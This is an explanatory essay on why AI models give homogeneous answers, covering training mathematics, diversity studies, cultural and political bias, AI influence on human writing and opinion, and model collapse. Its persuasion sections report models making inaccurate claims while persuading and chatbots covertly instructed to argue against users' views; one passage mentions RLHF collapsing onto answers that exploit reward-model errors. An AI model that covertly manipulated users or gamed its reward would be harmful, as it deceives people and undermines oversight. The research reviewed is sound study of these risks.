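Having many AI models to choose from protects unpopular ideas only if the models give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models from several companies, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river. Other researchers have since disputed much of the study, but not this result. The way models learn partly explains it, and a little mathematics shows why a model repeats common ideas and how its developer can make it stop.

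### How a model copies its corpus

A corpus is the text a model trains on. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 answers to the question "Did printing cause the Reformation?", and 700 of them start with "Yes", 200 with "Partly" and 100 with "No". Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that comes next. If the model gives the three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, its average penalty is 0.80. If it gives them a third each, the penalty is 1.10, and if it gives them 90%, 7% and 3%, the penalty is 0.96. The penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the shares in the corpus, so training pushes the model towards those shares.

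This first stage therefore doesn't exaggerate common ideas. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that it produces a model that approximates its training distribution, meaning how often different words, facts, styles and views occur in the text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the penalty as a measure of coverage, because it becomes very large when something turns up that the model gave almost no probability.

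A model can accurately reproduce how often ideas appear in its training data and still misrepresent what people think. An idea's share of the data depends on how many passages express it, so someone who posts every day counts for more than someone who never writes.

Models are also less accurate about things that are rare in their training data. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues attribute this to training that aims for good results on average. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that this harms small groups, and that a model's answer may not show that the topic was rare in its training data. Kalai and colleagues calculate that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays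 wrong. Minority views may therefore seldom appear in a model's answers, and may be garbled when they do.

### What temperature changes

The program that generates the answer can change these shares through the temperature, *T*. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At *T* = 1 the shares stay the same. At *T* = 0.5 it squares each probability, which gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. After rescaling, "Yes" has about 91%, "Partly" 7% and "No" 2%. As *T* approaches zero, the share of "Yes" approaches 100%. Above 1 the shares become more equal. For example, at *T* = 2 they are about 52%, 28% and 20%.

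Lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens more likely. This usually favours the most likely idea, but not always, because answers expressing the same view can start in different ways. Suppose the people who think printing caused the Reformation start their answers in seven different ways, each in 100 of the passages, while everyone else starts with "Partly" or "No". At *T* = 0.5, the majority view falls to 58%, and "Partly" rises to 33% because it is now the most common opening.

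*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains that applying a temperature to whole texts would take too much computing to do exactly, and that applying it token by token is a poor substitute. Raising the temperature token by token adds variety but makes the text less coherent, so developers cannot raise it very far.

### What rewards change

Post-training can change the shares more deliberately. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict which they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to increase its average reward without moving too far from its original probabilities. The new probabilities *q* should maximise the average reward minus β times the average of ln(*q*/*p*), where *p* is the original probability and both averages are over the new model's answers. The average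 of ln(*q*/*p*), called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so *r* − β ln(*q*/*p*) must be the same for every answer, where *r* is the answer's reward. This means *q* is proportional to *p*·exp(*r*/β). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses this formula.

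Suppose the developer gives "No" a reward of 1 and the other answers 0, with β = 0.5. The factor for "No" is exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises its weight from 0.10 to 0.74. After rescaling, "No" has 45%, "Yes" 43% and "Partly" 12%, so the rarest view in the corpus is now the model's most common answer.

| Setting | "Yes" | "Partly" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus, and a model that copies it | 70% | 20% | 10% |
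| *T* = 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| *T* = 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Reward of 1 for "No", β = 0.5 | 43% | 12% | 45% |
| Reward of 1 for "Yes", β = 0.5 | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| Reward of 1 for "No", β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

(The rows with rewards assume *T* = 1, and rounding makes one of them add up to 101%.)

The last row shows how much the result depends on β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes β as the penalty for moving away from the original model. With no penalty, the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model, and a low penalty has nearly the same result. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a reward just 0.01 higher than another answer's multiplies an answer's probability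 relative to the other by about 22,000.

Equal rewards don't make answers equally likely, because the original probabilities remain in the formula. If the developer rewards all three answers equally, their shares stay at 70, 20 and 10, whatever β is. Xiao and colleagues show that keeping the original probabilities can count a majority twice. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model already favoured A by 80 to 20. With β = 1, the trained model gives A a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and B a weight of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so it favours A by about 90 to 10. The raters were split 70 to 30, and the trained model exaggerates that split even though the reward model measured it perfectly.

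Real training only approximates the formula, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, and the errors tend to reduce variety further. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that cannot represent the ideal mixture of good answers tends to produce only a few of them, and fewer as β shrinks.

Rewards can also make a model produce something that is almost absent from its corpus. If the original model would give the right answer to a problem once in a million attempts, a reward of 1 with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 485 million, which makes it nearly certain. But training can reward an answer only after the model has produced it, which would take about a million attempts here. This works best where a computer can check each answer, as it often can in mathematics but not for a metaphor or an opinion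 about the Reformation. That is probably one reason why AI has produced new results so quickly in mathematics.

### How alike the answers are

Researchers call a fall in the variety of texts, styles or views homogenisation. They usually measure it with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a program generates from each text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for very similar texts and near 0 for unrelated ones.

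For their main test, Jiang and colleagues chose 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

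Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study compared these figures only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request would look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than Jiang and colleagues' comparison suggested.

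Schaeffer and colleagues also found that answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve subjects they tested. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers about time that they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of those from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply be copying them. Jiang and colleagues collected no answers from people for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot with three requests, but did not use the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

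In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used answers that volunteers had written for a public collection of conversations. They gave the same 390 requests, in 13 languages, to 23 open-weight models.

| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

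Switching models therefore recovers about half of the variety that one model lacks. The human sample is small, about three answers per request, and the models' answers were four times as long as the human ones. A simpler measure, the overlap in four-letter sequences, gave the same result, even when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters.

The clearest evidence comes from counting models' answers directly, without embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," eight times each. *Oak* made up 95% of the trees, *hammer* 95% of the tools and *carrot* 92% of the vegetables. When Parikh asked only for a word, 46% of the answers were *serendipity*.

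For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with an older survey in which American students listed examples, using only each student's first answer. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named *oak* as their first tree. At that rate, asking three people for a tree would produce at least one answer other than *oak* about 97% of the time, compared with about 14% for three models. The main exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named the United States, their own country, but the models named it twice in 820 answers.

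The students were from one country and answered about twenty years ago, so a wider group of people would probably have varied more. One-word answers also don't measure style or argument. Still, this is good evidence that models are more alike than people when many answers are equally right, and that a reader who consults several chatbots gets fewer independent opinions than it seems.

### Where the sameness comes from

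Parikh found that the models' most frequent answer was the most common word in its category in only 14 of 96 categories, so models do not simply copy word frequencies. *Potato* is about three times as common as *carrot* in ordinary text but made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables the models named. On average, the most frequent answer in a category had a 63% share, compared with the 12% it would have had if the models' answers had been chosen in proportion to word frequency.

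This counts against the simplest version of the frequency explanation, but not against the theory of training, which concerns how often a word follows a particular request. People may give *carrot* as an example of a vegetable more often than *potato*, which they mention mostly in recipes. Nobody seems to have measured those frequencies in a full training corpus.

Researchers also disagree about which stage of training is responsible. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a review, reports that earlier studies most consistently point to post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly reveals a preference the base model already has. They trained a base model on about 950 ordinary examples of how to answer requests and 30 examples of how to write a metaphor, none of them about the test subjects. Right after this training, the model favoured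 particular metaphors for four of the five subjects.

The researchers then added a single new example for each subject. When the example used the model's existing favourite, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When it used something unlikely, such as "time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The model adopted an unlikely comparison only after five to seven copies were added. A developer can therefore teach a model unusual answers, but only by deliberately repeating them.

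Parikh's measurements partly support both accounts. Parikh tested copies of OLMo 3.1, an open model, that its developer had published from each stage of training. The base model gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model on example requests and answers, the figure was 54%, and later training on preferences and rewards raised it only to 57%. However, when Parikh looked at the probabilities of the main candidate answers, the base model already ranked the common one first in 68% of categories, so fine-tuning strengthened a mild preference that was already there.

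The OLMo base model never produced *serendipity* in 199 tries, but after fine-tuning it became the most common answer, at 14%. Later training stages reduced its share to 2%. The fine-tuning data included conversations in which a made-up random-word tool returned *serendipity* more often than any other word. But the word appeared in only 395 of more than two million examples, so Parikh does not claim that the tool was the cause.

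Two versions of DeepSeek's V3, built from the same base model, show how much post-training alone can change a model's answers. The earlier version, from March 2025, gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while the later V3.2 did so in seven. Parikh also measured how unusual each model's answers were among those of all the others. The earlier version scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, where each extra bit means the answers were half as common.

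Newer models are not steadily becoming more alike or more varied. GPT models' scores fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for a version of GPT-6.1, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, but some later Claude models scored higher, including Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. A model can also give unusual answers without giving varied ones. Claude Fable 5 named *gouda* as a cheese all eight times, while most models named *cheddar*.

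### Languages and cultures

About half of web pages are in English, though fewer than one person in five speaks it. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) cites a 2020 survey by Pratik Joshi and colleagues, which found that most of the world's languages receive little attention from language researchers. Models have few examples to learn from in those languages, so they make more mistakes when answering in them.

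Mistakes can make models' answers look more varied. In Davey and colleagues' study, Basque was the only language in which different models' answers were less alike than different people's. But the smallest models wrote partly incoherent text in some languages other than English, and incoherent answers rarely resemble each other. More generally, the better a model could translate into a language, the less varied its answers were relative to people's. Improving a model's Basque may therefore make its Basque answers more alike.

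Researchers often measure a model's cultural values by giving it survey questions that people in many countries have answered. In the best-known study, from 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) links such results to English-language training text and to the backgrounds of the people who rate answers during post-training.

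*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the same Western tilt in models from America, Europe, China and a Saudi–Chinese project, which would be surprising if training text were the cause. An Arabic-focused model did not move towards Arab values. The paper concludes that the tilt may come largely from the test, which asks ten questions in English and reduces the answers to a point on a two-dimensional map.

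*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three leading models ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as marriage and authority at work, for ten countries and in seven languages. It compared the 840 answers with each country's responses to the World Values Survey. The models' advice was generally more individualist than local opinion, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan it was less individualist, apparently because the models repeated an old stereotype of Japanese society. This is consistent with how models are trained, since their training data includes what people write about Japan as well as what Japanese people think.

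The language of the request had no consistent effect. When asked in a country's own language, Claude gave more collectivist answers and Gemini gave more individualist ones, while GPT-5.4 showed no difference. So people who use a local language cannot rely on getting answers that reflect local values.

### Political leanings and how to measure them

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from Pew opinion polls and compared the answers with those of different groups of Americans. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises the main result, that models trained on human ratings leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. The models also put too much weight on the most popular option, often giving it over 99% of the probability, as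 Xiao and colleagues note. A low β would tend to produce this effect.

Paul Röttger and colleagues questioned this kind of test in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Researchers usually force the model to choose an option, which real users hardly ever do. Models often gave different answers when they could respond freely, and small changes to the wording of a question could also change the result. A leaning that appears only under forced choice may not affect anyone who uses the chatbot.

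In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, participants thought nearly every model's answer leaned left. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived this lean, though Republicans thought it was stronger. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, participants found the answers more balanced.

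These judgments concern the answers people actually read, so they are better evidence than forced choices. But they measure what Americans see as slanted, and an accurate answer can seem slanted when the evidence favours one side. The dispute over Grok's answer about political violence was partly about this. To measure bias in such cases, a researcher must first decide what a fair answer would be.

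A fair answer in one language may not seem fair in another. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined where models placed the neutral position on 14 political topics in 16 languages. The position shifted with the language of the request, but no language shifted it in the same direction on every topic. A company that checks its model's neutrality only in English would miss these differences.

### Ways to get more varied answers

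People often want uniform answers, for example when they ask for the date of Easter. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) identifies creative writing, brainstorming and open-ended questions as the main tasks where variety matters. There are several ways to get more varied answers.

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to change the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings across 12 subjects and 15 models, including "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". All five raised the measured variety of the answers, and the poet persona nearly tripled the number of directions in which their embeddings spread out. Among answers the researchers could classify, the share giving the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas barely changed, so part of the gain in variety probably came from differences in wording.

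Parikh's test suggests that this is because a request for an unusual fruit has its own most common answer. When asked for one, 44 models gave 12 different fruits instead of four, but 44% of the answers were *durian* and 34% were *rambutan*.

A second method, described in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, collects a large pool of answers and picks a small set that is both good and varied. The chance of picking any two answers together is proportional to the product of their quality scores times 1 − *c*², where *c* is their cosine similarity. That last factor is 0.19 when *c* is 0.9 and 0.91 when *c* is 0.3, so two very different answers are nearly five times as likely to be picked together as two similar ones of the same quality. In tests on arithmetic problems, the method increased variety and barely reduced the chance that the set contained a right answer. But it can't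 add ideas that are missing from the pool, so if every answer there compares time to a river, every answer it picks will too.

Developers can also change the training. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the original model rarely gives. In the Reformation example with β = 0.5, a bonus of about 0.97 for "No" and 0.63 for "Partly" would give each of the three answers a one-third share. They report that this made language models' answers more varied without making them worse. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty for moving away from the original model with one that makes the shares of answers match the raters' preferences. Their first version made one small model write gibberish, so they restricted it to answers that the original model was reasonably likely to give. The restricted version matched the raters' preferences 29% better than standard training on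 one model and 41% better on another.

Both methods require someone to decide on the right mixture. Giving "Yes", "Partly" and "No" a third each treats the three views as equally good, and matching the raters makes their opinions the target. Copying the corpus also involves a choice, because a developer decides what goes into it.

Farrell and colleagues suggest building groups of models with different perspectives that debate one another. Davey and colleagues' results give this some support, since different models varied more than a single model did, though both varied less than people. Models that developers deliberately trained to differ might do better.

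### How print favoured the familiar

Early printers also favoured common ideas, because a book had to sell enough copies to cover its costs. Suppose 1,000 people within a printer's reach would buy a book about some question, and 700 favour one view, 200 another and 100 a third. If the printer has to sell 300 copies to break even, only the most popular view gets into print. Printing therefore excluded views with too few buyers, whereas a model is only less likely to produce uncommon views.

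A larger market helped unpopular views get into print. If the printer could reach 3,000 buyers through the fairs, even the least popular view would have 300, enough to cover the cost of printing it. A larger audience doesn't make a chatbot more likely to express unpopular views. At *T* = 0.5, the rarest view appears in 2% of answers whether the chatbot has a thousand users or a billion.

Printers and booksellers needed buyers, which explains why Venetian booksellers sold so many ancient and medieval works, and why most books printed before 1501 were in Latin, which educated people could read across Europe. The need for buyers also affected which form of a language printers used. In 1490 William Caxton, England's first printer, told a story about a merchant who asked a woman in Kent for "eggs". The woman, who called them "eyren", replied that she spoke no French. Caxton wondered which word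 he should print. Printers who wanted to sell to the whole country had to choose, and over time their choices helped make written English more uniform. Speakers of small languages waited longer for printed books. The first in Basque appeared in 1545, about ninety years after Gutenberg's Bible.

A chatbot can write in Basque or argue for an unpopular view at almost no extra cost, which no early printer could do. Its bias toward common ideas appears mainly when people don't ask for anything in particular. Readers who already know about a minority view can ask for it, but those who have never heard of it will mostly see the common answer.

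Printers also had a commercial reason to differ from one another. Adam Petri, for example, turned to Luther's writings in a city full of Latin textbooks. AI developers have less reason to make their models differ in post-training. People who rate a model's answers usually see only one or two at a time, so an answer isn't rated lower for being the same as every other company's.

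## How AI-written text changes what people write and believe

The sameness of chatbots' answers matters mainly if it changes how people write and think. To test this, researchers give an AI assistant to some people, chosen at random, and compare what they write or believe with a group that has no assistant. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond chance must come from the assistant. These experiments don't measure how often such changes happen in everyday life, so other researchers look for them in published papers, recorded conversations and ordinary chatbot use.

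### Writing with AI suggestions

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher than unaided ones for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly whether the story could become a book. Most of the gain went to people who had done badly on an earlier creativity test, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

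The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea from the model moved a story about 0.9 points closer to the average of its group. The scores of unaided stories spanned only about 8 points, so the shift was about a ninth of that range. Each writer did better by taking an idea from the model, but readers got a narrower set of stories. But all the ideas came from the same model. Answers from different models vary more, so writers who used different chatbots would probably converge less.

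*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each wrote three short pieces in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a short email asking for two weeks' leave. Some saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

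With AI suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian and an American piece rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Agarwal and colleagues also compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unaided writing. The Indians had moved towards the Americans' normal style nearly twice as far as the Americans had moved towards theirs. Indians who wrote about Diwali without help mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those with help more often wrote about sweets, gifts and joyous family gatherings.

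The emails are the best evidence that style changed as well as subject matter, since a request for leave gives people little reason to mention festivals or food. A program trained to tell Indian from American emails was right 83% of the time when they were written without AI and 60% when they were written with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 55% of the time. The study is small, and its tests treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent when they came from only 118 people, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

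Both experiments gave a model to every writer in the assisted groups, so they overstate the effect of AI when people choose whether to use it. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) measured this difference using the traces that an author's native language leaves in English research papers. Those traces have weakened since language models arrived, but they weakened more when the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract. The paper treats the larger drop as an upper limit, because real authors use AI selectively or not at all.

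### New words in papers and speech

The largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory concerns vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues, who estimated AI use in biomedical abstracts, also counted 454 words that had become unusually common in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The pandemic words named things, such as "remdesivir", whereas nearly all the 2024 words were stylistic, such as "delves", which appeared 28 times as often as expected.

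Speech is a better test than writing of whether people adopt words common in AI-written text, because they can't paste that text into an unscripted conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found early signs of such adoption in talks at machine learning conferences, but many conference speakers prepare their words in advance.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studies podcasts, and its latest version covers them up to April 2026. A program separated spontaneous conversation from scripted speech, leaving about 825,000 episodes. For each word that ChatGPT overuses, the researchers built a comparison from other words whose popularity had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimated ChatGPT's effect from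 the gap that opened afterward between the word and its comparison.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44% higher than the comparison predicted. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample of all subjects, but sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common. Use of "delve" then fell, and by early 2026 the word was less common than the comparison predicted. OpenAI's newer models used it less, and people had begun to treat it as a sign of AI writing. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has remained elevated.

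To find out how people pick up such words, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People adopt words from human partners to a similar extent, but a chatbot talks with millions of people at once.

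This is good evidence that AI has changed how some people talk, but the change was partly temporary and mostly limited to a few dozen words. It was also much faster than print's effect on language. The printers who followed Caxton took generations to make written English more uniform, whereas the use of "delve" rose and fell in about three years. People can say "delve" more often without changing their beliefs, so AI's effect on opinions has to be tested separately.

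### Slanted writing assistants

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. These people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

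*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments with 2,582 people that found the same pattern with biased autocomplete. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, who also worked on the study of Indian and American writers, told the magazine that few people realise the AI is influencing them.

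These experiments show that an AI assistant can change what people write and the opinions they report soon afterward, when many would want to be consistent with what they had just written. Whether the new opinions last a month is unknown.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Language models are, on average, no better than people at writing a single persuasive message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared the two and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Results varied a good deal between studies, so models may do better in some circumstances and worse in others.

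AI seems to persuade people more through conversation than through a single written message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A chat with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points compared with a control group, while a 200-word message from the same model moved it by about 7. In a follow-up a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

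*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but it tested far fewer people, and a gap of three points is easy to miss in a small sample.

Hackenburg and colleagues also examined what makes a model more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, so a developer can change a model's persuasiveness substantially without building a larger one. Using information about the user, such as age, party and existing opinion, added only 0.4 points. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring its arguments to each of them.

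The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. It also made some models less accurate. Of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or about six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had fewer than six claims, and 16% of them, or about one, were inaccurate.

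The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A likelier explanation for them is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

### How AI compares with human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against ordinary people, professional fundraisers and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

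The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI reply as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

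The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a small effect but unlikely to be chance. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is small enough that it could be chance.

How AI changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to how it changes their behaviour. In the same project, people who talked with an AI about Save the Children gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group, and those who talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people, found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most action. Supplying information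 was the best way to change opinions but had no special effect on behaviour.

### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

The participants in these earlier studies had agreed to discuss a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

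Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that the single open conversation moved it. In a ballot on a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in the hidden group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news to everyone's home page. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words against 212 in the open conversation, and people who encountered more of them were no more persuaded. Participants still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, a commercial risk for any company that tried this.

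The opinion scales in these studies differ, but dividing Velez and colleagues' five-point scale into hundredths makes them roughly comparable.

| What people received | Average change, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 | about 7 |
| A chat with GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| A chat with an elite debater | 8.3 |
| A chat with a leading AI model, 2026 study | 12.9 |
| The same, five to ten months later | 1.9 |
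| One open chat about basic income | about 12 |
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments about it | about 1 |

The effect on a population depends on how many people have such conversations. If 5% of voters each had one open political chat, all with models arguing for the same side, and each of them moved 12.9 points, the average shift across all voters would be about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points some months later. Few people seem to have such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting.

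Velez and colleagues compare their hidden effect with that of campaign advertisements, which is also small. An effect of that size could still matter in a close election. Their participants knew they were in a study and were paid to use the chatbot, so the effect in real life may be larger or smaller. The experiment tested only instructions on one subject, not retraining, which can make a model more persuasive. Chatbots can also change opinions without being told to persuade anyone, as *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found in spoken conversations.

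### When models train on model output

AI text on the web becomes training data for later models. Model collapse is a decline in quality across generations of models that train on more and more AI output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and warned that rare cases would disappear first.

The simplest case is a model that learns one number, such as the average length of a letter, from 100 letters. Its estimate has some random error. If the next model learns only from 100 letters that the first model wrote, it inherits that error and adds another of about the same size, so the variance of the error doubles. After *t* generations, the variance is *t* times the first model's, so it grows without limit.

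If each new model trains on all the letters so far, including the original human ones, the new batch in generation *t* is only one of *t* batches, so its error gets a weight of 1/*t* and adds 1/*t*² to the variance. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) shows that this limit applies to many standard statistical models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found in experiments that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it.

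In those experiments, models generated the data by sampling from their own probabilities. Chatbots often use a lower temperature, which favours common answers. The table starts from the earlier mix of passages on whether printing caused the Reformation: 70% "Yes", 20% "Partly" and 10% "No". It assumes that each model learns the shares in its training text exactly and writes at a temperature of 0.5. It shows the share of "No" passages in each model's training text for three ways of assembling that text.

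| Model | Only the previous model's output | Original human text plus all earlier output | Half new human text, half the previous model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 1.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Third | 0.04% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Fourth | under 0.001% | 3.2% | 5.2% |

(The second method adds the same amount of AI output each time as there was human text at the start.)

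When AI output replaces human text in the training data, the rarest view has almost vanished by the third successive model. Adding the output to a fixed stock of human text slows the decline but does not stop it, because human text makes up a shrinking part of the total. A steady supply of new human text stops the decline at about half the view's original share. This calculation leaves out post-training, which can bring a rare view back.

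Chance alone can also remove a rare view, even at a temperature of 1. If one passage in 1,000 expresses it, a sample of 1,000 passages will miss it about 37% of the time. A model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it.

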